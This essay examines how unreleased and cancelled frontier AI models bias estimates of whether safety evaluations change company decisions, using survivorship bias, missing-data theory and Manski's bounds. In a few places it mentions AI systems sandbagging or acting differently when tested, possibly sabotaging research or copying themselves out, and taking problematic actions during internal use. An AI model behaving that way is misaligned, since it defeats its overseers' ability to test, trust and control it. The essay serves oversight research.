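# Unreleased AI models, abandoned training runs and what they mean for judging the influence of safety evaluations

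## Which decisions about frontier AI models stay out of public view?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build most of these models, which people use through products such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Before releasing a model, the developer usually tests whether it could do serious harm and publishes some of the results. Governments and researchers would like to know whether companies hold back, delay or redesign models because of what the tests find.

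It is hard to establish which decisions stay out of public view, because companies announce the models they launch and seldom mention the ones they don't. One exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026 after it scored poorly on tests of its behaviour, as Jackson reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). But a launch follows many earlier decisions, and at nearly every one the company could have chosen not to go ahead without anyone outside noticing.

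### From plan to launch

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient model to follow, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it covers several steps that usually stay private.

Staff plan a model's size, training data and computing power before training begins, but the company can still decide not to train it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-mandated scientific review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A model that is never trained has no test results and no weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model), and leaves at most an internal proposal.

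If the plan goes ahead, pretraining comes next. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, images or audio, and the model learns, for instance, to predict the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge that is still unrefined. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called snapshots, which they can test. Anthropic had early indications while training Mythos Preview that the model would be very capable. A company might also abandon a run at this stage because the model is learning too slowly, another project needs the chips, or a snapshot has done something alarming. Outsiders would see nothing in any of these cases.

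In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so deciding when it is finished is partly a matter of judgement. If a model falls short, its developer can return to an earlier snapshot or use the model as a teacher in distillation, where another model learns by imitating its outputs. The developer may then release the second model under a different name. Anyone counting unreleased models has to decide whether to include the teacher.

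At some point the developer's own staff begin to use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Employees may use the model to write code or run experiments while it is still in training, and some models are never released outside the company. Stix and colleagues expect that a growing number of systems will be used only internally, possibly until they are retired. A company that uses a model to automate its own research gets further ahead of its competitors and has little reason to share that model.

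A few unreleased models have come to light. Bengio and colleagues mention an experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), another unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

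Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on February 24, 2026. It first held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's earlier models had gone into wide internal use without such a review.

The remaining question is who else gets access. Testers found that Mythos Preview could, on its own, discover and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model to some organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. It published the system card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

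Limited access of this sort is one of several outcomes between release and refusal. Anthropic later released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. A company can also delay or cancel a launch. The public learns of a delay only if the company has already announced a date or chooses to talk about it.

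### Evaluations, safety frameworks and system cards

Dangerous capability evaluations, one of two kinds of test relevant to these decisions, measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had experts probe Mythos Preview for biological risk, ran trials of how much it helped people with virology protocols, and tested it on software vulnerabilities. Evaluators often run such tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

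An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, including whether it deceives users, takes destructive shortcuts, or exceeds its permissions. A model can do well on alignment evaluations and badly on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, or the reverse. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by essentially all available measures, but kept it from general release because of its capabilities.

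Neither kind of test is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently, and that some underperform in evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. A clean result therefore leaves some doubt, and two companies with the same result could reasonably make different decisions.

A safety framework is a document in which a company states in advance what it will do about such results. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Typically, a company commits to applying certain safeguards, such as tighter security or restricted access, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set the thresholds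 and what happens when a model crosses one. Most of these commitments remain voluntary.

These commitments do not generally oblige a company to withhold a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, the day of the launch, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released the model because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", as it had put it shortly before the launch. OpenAI stood to gain from the launch and also judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for checking such judgements before a release.

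The results reach the public mainly through the system card, a document on a model's tests and safeguards that can run to more than 200 pages. System cards normally appear with a launch, because customers need to know what they are getting and a company with no product to explain would gain nothing by giving competitors information. A company's own rules can also tie disclosure to release. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, but its duty to discuss a significantly more capable new model between those reports applies when it releases that model. The card for Mythos Preview was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available. Several jurisdictions have begun to require some disclosure by law, though Bengio and colleagues consider these measures too recent to know how useful they will be.

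### What it means for an evaluation to influence a decision

The influence of an evaluation is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the evaluation. The comparison should cover whether and when the company launched the model, what safeguards it used and who got access. No one can observe what the company would have done without the evaluation, and even the people who made the decision may be unsure.

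A launch is therefore ambiguous evidence of a safety evaluation's influence. The evaluation had no influence if the tests found nothing and the company would have launched anyway, or if they found a danger and the company went ahead regardless. But it did change the outcome if a clean result persuaded a hesitant company to launch, or if the tests found a danger and the company changed the product before launching it.

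GPT-6 Astra looks like an example of this last possibility. In August 2026, OpenAI ran internal evaluations and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It then expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model came out four weeks later, with stronger protections and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Someone who recorded only the launch would miss all of this. But not every change can be credited to the evaluations, since OpenAI also drew lessons from the Hugging Face attack and might have tightened its safeguards after that anyway.

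A cancellation is equally hard to interpret. The model may have been too expensive to run or weaker than a rival's, or a better version may have been nearly ready. Several such reasons can hold at once, and the bad test result may only have tipped a close decision. Suppose that ten models all do badly in testing. Without the tests, the company would have launched nine of them, but with the results it launches six. The tests have stopped three launches, which is a large effect. Yet an observer with a complete list of outcomes would see six launches that suggest the tests made no difference, and four cancellations, with no way to tell which one would have happened anyway.

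An evaluation can also influence a decision when a safety framework does not require it to. Anthropic attributes its decision on Mythos Preview largely to the cyber capabilities that testing revealed, but says in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that account is accurate, the tests changed the outcome without the framework requiring the change. The findings may also affect other models, since Anthropic intends to use them when it decides on the release of later Claude models.

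### The missing information on models in internal use

Bengio and colleagues list the lack of public information on how companies develop general-purpose AI as a main gap in the evidence. The public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are built, safeguarded, evaluated and deployed, and least about the systems that companies use internally. Leading companies have internal models more capable than any they offer to the public. Developers know what safety problems arose during development and how each model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private.

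Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping these decisions private, including trade secrets and security. But outsiders cannot replace the missing information with their own research, because training a comparable model costs too much. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but say there is no public evidence for or against this.

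In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, criticises the habit of treating release as the moment when risk begins. Testing just before release suits products such as cars and drugs, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer only possesses it or uses it in-house. Thieves may steal the weights, and employees may misuse the model out of conviction or for gain. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and this could happen even during training. A test after months of internal use comes too late to guard against any of these risks during that time.

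According to METR, a company can stop outsiders from misusing a model by withdrawing it from the public, and can end the risks of internal use by no longer using it. But stopping a training run does not remove the danger of theft, because the weights still exist.

METR therefore argues that developers should test earlier, at least before widespread internal use. They should forecast a planned model's capabilities and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. They should also publish how they decide whether to scale up, and protect whistleblowers so that the public has some assurance that developers follow the published process. METR would keep testing before release, which it considers probably necessary but insufficient. It concedes that openness can conflict with security, since secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft.

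Events in 2026 have strengthened the argument. The unnamed model in the Hugging Face attack had never gone on sale, so a check at launch would not have caught it. Anthropic's 24-hour review is roughly the kind of early check METR had asked for. But the company still reported problematic actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview, and found faults in its safety processes only after internal use had begun.

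METR has since tried to put the idea into practice. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone has launched anything. Such arrangements can bring outside reviewers much closer to the hidden decisions, but what the reviewers see does not automatically become public. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

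## How does a record made up mostly of launches mislead?

Any estimate of how often evaluations stop a model has to start from the decisions that companies make public. These include nearly every launch but only some of the cancellations, so they can make evaluations look weaker than they are or, under some conditions, stronger. Researchers in fields such as air warfare and school surveys have faced the same problem, and their methods help work out how large the error could be.

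### Survivorship bias and Wald's bombers

Survivorship bias arises when researchers see only the cases that passed some filter. The usual illustration is a story about American bombers in the Second World War. The military planned to add armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The mathematician Abraham Wald argued that the armour should go where those planes had few holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

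Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice to the military. But W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the same wartime research group, recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts of the plane with the most hits, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was.

Wald's memoranda are more useful here than the legend. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, Wald (1980) assumed that the number of planes sent into combat and the number of hits on each returning plane were known. In one example, 400 planes fly and 380 return, 320 of them with no hits and 60 with between one and five. Judging by the survivors alone, hits look harmless, because every plane whose hits can be counted made it home.

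To bring in the 20 missing planes, Wald needed some assumptions. The main ones were that enemy fire had brought all of them down and that earlier hits did not weaken a plane. Let q be the chance that a plane survives any one hit. The planes that came back with two hits are then only a fraction q² of those that would have taken two hits if the bullets had been harmless. Dividing each group of survivors by its chance of survival should give the share of all planes that took at least one hit, which was 20%:

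0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing the plane. Without having seen any of the 20 lost planes, Wald could estimate that the first hit downed about 12 of them.

This worked because Wald knew that 400 planes had taken off. The equivalent figure for AI is the total number of models that companies made a decision about, including those outsiders never heard of, and only the companies know it. Wald could also assume that nearly all the missing planes had been lost for the same reason, whereas an AI model may be missing because it was dangerous, expensive or not very good.

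### Selecting cases by their outcome

Researchers can also create bias through the cases they choose. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined the claim that repressing organised labour helps developing countries grow. Scholars had based this claim on fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments tightly controlled workers. Geddes objected that looking only at successes supplies "only half the information needed", because slow-growing countries might repress labour just as much.

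Geddes then scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a wider set of developing countries the figure was 7%, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly, if anything. The pattern that had inspired the theory did not appear in the wider set, though Geddes points out that such a simple comparison cannot refute the theory.

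To judge how much a bad test result influences a company's decision to withhold a model, one needs to know how often models with bad results are released. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra both produced worrying test results, and their developers held them back. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Someone who looked only at the two withheld models could easily conclude, wrongly, that worrying results keep models off the market.

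The East Asian comparison had a less obvious flaw. The region happened to grow unusually fast, so choosing countries from it was almost the same as choosing them for fast growth. A study of the AI companies that publish the most could have a similar flaw if those companies are also the most willing to hold a model back.

The choice of period can also mislead. Geddes's example is an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued from Chile's history that inflation would come under control once rival groups realised that their struggle over incomes was futile. The essay's figures ended in 1961, after two years of fairly low inflation under a conservative government. Later figures showed no sign that anyone had learned this. Similarly, several of the best-known decisions to withhold or delay a frontier model date from 2026, and a researcher who starts counting because of that cluster may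 mistake an unusual year for a trend.

Geddes still sees a use for studies of selected cases, since they can show in detail how something comes about and suggest possible causes. A close account of how Anthropic came to withhold Mythos Preview could show that test results can change a decision, but not how often they do. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that researchers should worry about this bias even if they don't want to generalise. That seems right for Mythos Preview too, since knowing what Anthropic did with models whose cyber findings were milder would help us judge whether the findings were decisive in this case.

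### Data that are missing because of their value

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin approached the problem more generally by asking when it is safe to ignore the reasons for a gap in the data. His conditions led to a classification that statisticians still use. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates it with a school survey of pupils' age, gender and obesity. The school knows every pupil's age and gender, but some pupils do not report their weight.

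If pupils simply lose their questionnaires, the data are missing completely at random. The remaining answers are fewer but still representative.

Suppose instead that teenagers refuse to answer out of rebelliousness, whatever they weigh. Statisticians call these data missing at random, a confusing name because the gaps do follow a pattern. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that even specialists had used the term inconsistently. Rubin's condition is roughly that, given everything we observed, the chance of this particular pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. The school can then correct for the gaps by estimating obesity separately at each age.

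But obese pupils may withhold their weight because they are embarrassed. Whether a weight is missing then depends on the weight itself, so the data are missing not at random. The survey will underestimate obesity, and adjusting for age and gender may not fix this.

For a cancelled AI model, the missing value is the reason for the cancellation. If outsiders learned of cancellations only through chance leaks, the reasons might be missing completely at random. They would be missing at random if some companies were more open than others but each was as open about safety cancellations as about other cancellations. They are more likely to be missing not at random, because a company knows why it dropped a model when it decides whether to tell anyone. It may publicise a cancellation that makes it look responsible, or hide one that would alarm customers. Public launches make the problem worse because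 a company can hardly keep them secret.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook chapter, suggests handling data that are missing not at random by looking for more information about the causes of the gaps or by calculating how the results would change under different assumptions about them.

### How disclosure changes the observed stop rate

The calculation is fairly simple. Call a decision a safety stop if an evaluation kept a model from launching, and let P be the true stop rate, meaning the share of all models that end in a safety stop. Let d1 be the disclosure rate of safety stops and d0 the disclosure rate of all other decisions, including launches. Publicly known safety stops then make up a share P·d1 of all decisions, and other publicly known decisions make up (1 − P)·d0. Someone who counts only what is public will find:

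observed stop rate = P·d1 / (P·d1 + (1 − P)·d0)

If d1 and d0 are equal, this reduces to P and the observed rate is correct. The record understates the influence of evaluations when d1 is below d0 and overstates it when d1 is above. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so secrecy alone does not bias the estimate. For example, the observed rate would be correct if companies disclosed half of their safety stops and half of everything else.

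Suppose companies decide whether to launch 40 models. They launch 30, stop 4 because of evaluations, and drop 6 for other reasons, such as cost. They disclose 2 of the 4 stops and 1 of the 6 other cancellations, so outsiders know of 33 decisions. P is 4/40, d1 is 2/4, and d0 is 31/36, because 30 launches and 1 other cancellation are public. The observed stop rate is 2/33, or 6.1%, when the true rate is 10%.

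Someone who looks only at cancellations would find three public ones, two of them for safety. They might conclude that safety concerns explain two-thirds of cancellations, when the true share is 4 out of 10. The same formula accounts for this error, since companies disclosed half of their safety cancellations but only a sixth of the others. So one commentator could write that tests hardly ever stop a model, and another that most cancelled models failed a safety test, and both would be quoting the public figures correctly.

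The table below varies the number of safety stops that become public and keeps everything else the same.

| Safety stops disclosed, out of 4 | Observed stop rate | Safety stops among known cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/31 = 0% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 1 | 1/32 = 3.1% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 2 | 2/33 = 6.1% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 3 | 3/34 = 8.8% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 4 | 4/35 = 11.4% | 4/5 = 80% |
| True value | 4/40 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

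The observed stop rate is too high only if all four safety stops become public. Most other decisions are launches, which are always public, so d0, the share of those other decisions that are public, is 86% even if companies disclose no safety stops. The observed rate can also be too low by much more than it can be too high. It falls to zero if companies hide every safety stop, and it reaches its maximum of 11.8% if they disclose all four and none of the other cancellations.

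However, this assumes that companies drop few models for other reasons. If they had dropped 60 instead of 6, and had still disclosed only one of them, the public record would look the same, with 33 decisions and 2 safety stops. But the true stop rate would be 4/94, or 4.3%, and the observed 6.1% would be too high. If they had dropped 32, the observed rate would be exactly right. We therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the observed rate is too high or too low. That depends partly on the total number of decisions, which changes a great deal depending on whether one counts small experimental models and plans that never reached training.

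### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification as an alternative to guessing at the missing cases. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains the approach. It starts with what the data establish without any assumptions about the missing cases, and usually gives a range instead of a single number.

For a simple proportion the range is easy to find. Let s be the share of decisions that outsiders can see, and r the stop rate among those. At one extreme, none of the unseen decisions was a safety stop. At the other, all of them were. As Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, sets out for the probability of any event, the true rate must then lie between

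r·s and r·s + (1 − s)

In the example, outsiders can see 33 of the 40 decisions. The true stop rate must lie between 5% (2/40), if none of the 7 hidden decisions were stops, and 22.5% (9/40), if all of them were. The width of this range, 17.5 percentage points, equals the share of decisions that are hidden.

More data of the same kind, such as another year of system cards, wouldn't narrow the range, because it would add information about launched models but not about the hidden ones. If companies made decisions about another 40 models and disclosed them in the same way, there would be 4 known safety stops and 14 hidden decisions out of 80, and the range would still be 5% to 22.5%. Manski stresses that an identification problem like this differs from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

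The bounds assume that companies give the true reasons for the cancellations they disclose. If one company cited safety but had dropped its model to save money, only one of the known cases would be a safety stop, and the lower bound would fall to 1/40.

According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should accept that they can't always draw conclusions as strong as they would like. I agree with him in this example, because even the wide range rules out the views that evaluations stop no models or that they stop at least half.

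All this depends on knowing that there were 40 models. Without that total, an outsider knows of 33 decisions and 2 safety stops, but not how many decisions are hidden. The range widens quickly as the number of hidden decisions grows.

| Hidden decisions | Lowest possible stop rate | Highest possible stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/33 = 6.1% | 2/33 = 6.1% |
| 7 | 2/40 = 5.0% | 9/40 = 22.5% |
| 33 | 2/66 = 3.0% | 35/66 = 53.0% |
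| 100 | 2/133 = 1.5% | 102/133 = 76.7% |

If companies hid between zero and 100 decisions, the stop rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 76.7%. With no limit on the number of hidden decisions, the range approaches 0% to 100%, and the only firm finding left is that evaluations stopped at least two models. A company could therefore help a good deal by publishing the number of models it had considered, even without names or reasons.

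### What it costs to narrow the range

Researchers can narrow the range by assuming something about the hidden decisions, but the more they assume, the less believable their conclusions become. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

The strongest common assumption is that the hidden cases resemble the visible ones. If the 7 hidden decisions had the same stop rate as the 33 visible decisions, the overall rate would be 6.1%. But all 7 must be cancellations, because launches are public, so it seems more sensible to compare them with the known cancellations, two-thirds of which were safety stops. Applying that share to all 10 cancellations gives a stop rate of 16.7% across all 40 decisions. The true rate is 10%, so the first estimate is much too low and the second much too high. Both calculations treat the data as missing at random and differ only in which visible cases stand in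 for the hidden ones.

Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. He also showed that the data cannot refute it in its standard form, since they contain nothing about the missing outcomes. Mohan and Pearl are somewhat more optimistic and derive tests for certain versions, but agree that it is extremely hard in practice to establish whether the assumption holds. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that people who use standard methods for filling gaps do not always realise what they are assuming.

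A weaker assumption is that companies are at least as likely to disclose a safety stop as any other cancellation, perhaps because a safety stop makes them look responsible. If there were 10 cancellations, at most 6 could then be safety stops. With 7, companies would have disclosed 2 of the 7 safety stops but 1 of the 3 other cancellations, which is a higher rate. The range therefore shrinks to between 5% and 15%. If we also assume that companies are at most four times as likely to disclose a safety stop as another cancellation, there must be at least 4 safety stops, and the range becomes 10% to 15%.

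These assumptions are more plausible than an exact match, but they could still be wrong. A company might well prefer saying that a model was too expensive to admitting that it was dangerous. If companies were less likely to disclose safety stops than other cancellations, there would have to be at least 7 safety stops, and the stop rate would be between 17.5% and 22.5%, which does not overlap with the previous range. Which range is right depends on what motivates companies to disclose, and the 33 visible decisions cannot show that.

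One could also use data from another company or period. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes a method from Manski and Pepper for cases where two groups are probably similar but not identical. The researcher sets a limit on how much the two could plausibly differ. If one company opened all its files and had a stop rate of 12%, and we assumed that the rate in our example was within 5 percentage points of that, it would have to lie between 7% and 17%. The 5-point limit is hard to justify. A wide limit adds little information, while a tight one may conflict with the other evidence, so that no rate satisfies every assumption.

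Assuming that several groups have exactly the same rate can narrow the range of possible rates even more. In Manski's example, the survival rates of three clinicians' patients are somewhere between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50% and 60%. The first clinician's range is the narrowest but doesn't affect the result. The assumption is hard to defend for AI companies, because they set different thresholds and have different attitudes to risk. Its advantage is that data can disprove it, since two companies whose ranges don't overlap can't have the same stop rate.

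Manski notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that better data can ease the trade-off between strong conclusions and credible ones. In the 40-model example, learning the reason for one hidden decision narrows the range by 2.5 percentage points without any new assumption. An auditor who could see the full list and pick some of the hidden decisions at random would help even more. The reasons for the others would then be missing completely at random, because the auditor's draw, not the company, would determine which ones were revealed. The auditor could estimate the rest with ordinary sampling methods, although with only 7 hidden decisions it would be simpler to check them all.

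### Launches that evaluations change

Even an accurate stop rate would omit launches that evaluations altered but did not prevent. For example, GPT-6 Astra would count as an ordinary launch. If evaluations had delayed or changed 12 of the 30 launches in the example, they would have influenced 16 of the 40 decisions, or 40%, which is four times the stop rate.

These changes are also harder to count than the launches. Suppose that companies acknowledge 5 of the 12 and say nothing useful about the other 25 launches. Counting the 2 safety stops, outsiders know of 7 decisions that evaluations influenced. They cannot rule out that evaluations also influenced the 25 remaining launches or the 7 hidden cancellations. The share of decisions that evaluations influenced could be anywhere from 17.5% (7/40) to 97.5% (39/40), even though the total number of decisions is known and every launch is public.

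A further problem is that we cannot observe what a company would have done without the evaluation. Manski treats the effects of medical treatments as the same kind of missing-data problem, because we see how patients fare with the treatment they received but never how they would have fared with another. For an outcome such as survival, the worst-case range for the rate under a treatment is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive it. If companies evaluate every frontier model, we have no data on unevaluated models, so the launch rate without evaluation could be anything from 0% to 100%.

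This difficulty doesn't arise in the invented example, where evaluations are assumed to have stopped four models. For a real cancellation, someone would have to show that the company would otherwise have released the model. The best evidence would probably be internal documents from before the evaluation results, such as a record of an approved launch date or a signed contract with a customer.

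## Can evaluations stop a model that is never proposed?

A company may expect a planned model to do badly in an evaluation, work out the consequences, and never start the training run. The evaluation would then have influenced the company, but an auditor would find no test result and no cancellation. Even a complete list of the 40 decisions in the invented example would miss this kind of influence.

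### A run that no longer pays

Suppose a model would bring in 100 and cost 90 to train. The profit is 10, so the company goes ahead. Now suppose the company's safety framework requires it to delay the launch after a bad test result until stronger safeguards are ready. The company puts the chance of such a result at 30%, and the delay would cost it 60. The expected cost of delay is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the expected profit falls from 10 to −8. A company that cares only about expected profit will not begin the run, and the same holds for any chance of delay above one in six.

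The same test could not have stopped this model after training. The company would already have spent the 90, and a delayed model would still bring in 40, so the company would launch it late. A test that can only delay a model once it is trained may therefore stop a company from training it in the first place.

Anticipation also makes the tests look weaker. A company might plan ten models with these costs and revenues, of which five have a 30% chance of a bad result and five have a 5% chance. It drops the first five and trains the other five, each with an expected profit of 7. If it had trained all ten, it could have expected 1.75 bad results. With only the safer five, there is a 77% chance that outsiders see five launches and no bad results. They might conclude that the tests had no effect, even though the tests had halved the number of models trained.

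Instead of dropping the run, the company could spend 6 on safeguards in advance, reducing the chance of a delay from 30% to 5%. The expected profit would then be 100 − 90 − 6 − 3 = 1, and the run would go ahead with better protection. The company could also train a smaller model unlikely to reach the threshold. In either case, outsiders would see an ordinary launch.

The calculation assumes that the company would accept the delay, but the company wrote the rule and can change it. If staff think there is only a one-in-three chance that management would enforce the delay, its expected cost falls from 18 to 6 and the run is profitable again. Even with an expected loss of 8, the run is the better choice if staying out would cost the company 15 because a rival would take its customers.

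### Anticipation in politics, courts and war

Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to measure power. Carl Friedrich's *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust what they ask for to what they think others will accept. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates the rule with a US president who sends Congress only those bills that a majority is likely to pass. Even if Congress enacts every one, this hardly shows that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, if an AI company trains only models it expects to pass its tests, we can learn little from its clean record about how strict the tests are.

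*Two Faces of Power* (1962) had already noted that sociologists kept finding power in American communities highly concentrated, while political scientists kept finding it widely spread. It attributed the difference partly to political scientists studying only actual decisions. They overlooked what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making, in which prevailing values and rules keep a grievance from becoming an issue that someone has to decide.

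Their example comes from a study of a small town. The school administrators had grievances but decided not to raise them, because they knew that rural values dominated the town and that it settled everything by unanimous vote. As a result, the town's leaders never had to make a decision about the grievances.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from deciding not to act. The difference matters for AI because it affects what evidence exists. An executive who does the calculation above and turns down the run has made a decision, probably recorded in a spreadsheet. If researchers never suggest the model because everyone knows it would cross a threshold, there may be no document.

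They also set out when a threat gives one party power over another. The threatened party must know what it is expected to do, regard the penalty as a loss, prefer complying to suffering that loss, and believe that the threat is serious. The last condition is doubtful when a company would have to penalise itself. People also sometimes misjudge a threat and give way to one that nobody meant to carry out. A company could likewise drop a model that would have passed its tests easily.

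George Priest and Benjamin Klein made a more precise version of this argument about courts in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They argued that the cases that reach a verdict are unrepresentative of all disputes. Trials are expensive, so the parties tend to settle when they agree on what the court would do. The remaining cases are mostly close ones, in which each side can reasonably expect to win. If both sides have equal amounts at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as the parties' predictions become more accurate, whether the law favors plaintiffs or defendants. A change in the law therefore alters which disputes people settle, but may barely change the win rate.

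Similarly, a stricter safety threshold could leave the share of models that fail unchanged, because companies would stop building the ones sure to fail. But there is no reason to expect the share to settle near half, because that result depends on two opposing parties both preferring a trial, while an AI company decides alone what to train.

James Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) describes a selection effect in international crises. When a country is obviously committed to defending an ally, most potential attackers leave the ally alone. Those who start a crisis anyway are unusually determined, so the defender's threats often fail in the crises that do occur. Someone who studied only crises might conclude that firm commitments don't work, because the cases where they worked never became crises. A strict AI threshold could look ineffective for the same reason. The risky models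 that a company trained despite the threshold would be the ones it wanted most, and it would push hard to launch them.

### What anticipation should leave behind

The obvious objection is that anyone could claim evaluations kept five models, or fifty, from being proposed, and no list of launches and cancellations could prove them wrong. Companies would also have an interest in making this claim, since it lets them take credit for restraint that nobody saw.

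Bachrach and Baratz faced the same complaint, that nobody can observe a nonevent. They conceded this, but replied that researchers can observe the grievance and the rules and values that suppress it. They answered the related objection that their approach required mind-reading by saying that courts routinely infer people's intentions from their actions.

A company that gives up a run because of an expected test result should leave similar traces. Someone must have estimated the chance and cost of a delay, and the estimate may survive in a budget or a board paper. If the company had already reserved chips for the run, it would have to release or reassign them. An investigator could check whether it did so soon after a worrying forecast or only after, say, a fall in revenue.

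We know roughly which documents to request from one company. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, including how likely the model was to need the next level of safeguards. The forecasts were meant to inform people such as executives and the board. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to have a designated officer report to the board every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy.

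If expected evaluation results influenced Anthropic's decisions about training runs, the company should have dropped, shrunk or postponed runs with worrying forecasts more often than equally expensive runs with reassuring ones. If the forecasts made no difference to what it approved, the claim of influence would be wrong for Anthropic. Only someone who can see the company's files could check this.

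Comparing companies is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Companies with binding thresholds should start fewer runs likely to cross them than companies without thresholds. But cautious companies are probably more willing to adopt such thresholds, and might have avoided those runs anyway. A rival may also take up the work a cautious company drops, which would make the difference between the two companies larger than the effect on the industry.

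One could also look for models that score just below a threshold. The company might have held them back to avoid crossing it, but lenient grading would produce the same pattern.

Without evidence of this kind, the number of models that evaluations have deterred is unknown. Treating that number as zero would be a mistake, and so would adding a guess at it to the count of models stopped.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

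Anthropic is a useful test case because in 2023 it committed to a very expensive response to bad test results, pausing training or delaying deployment, and in 2026 it dropped that commitment. The original policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The commitment applied whenever Anthropic could not meet the safeguards for a model's level. Anthropic planned to test models regularly during training, and to set the tests to trigger early enough to leave time to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force before the change, still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

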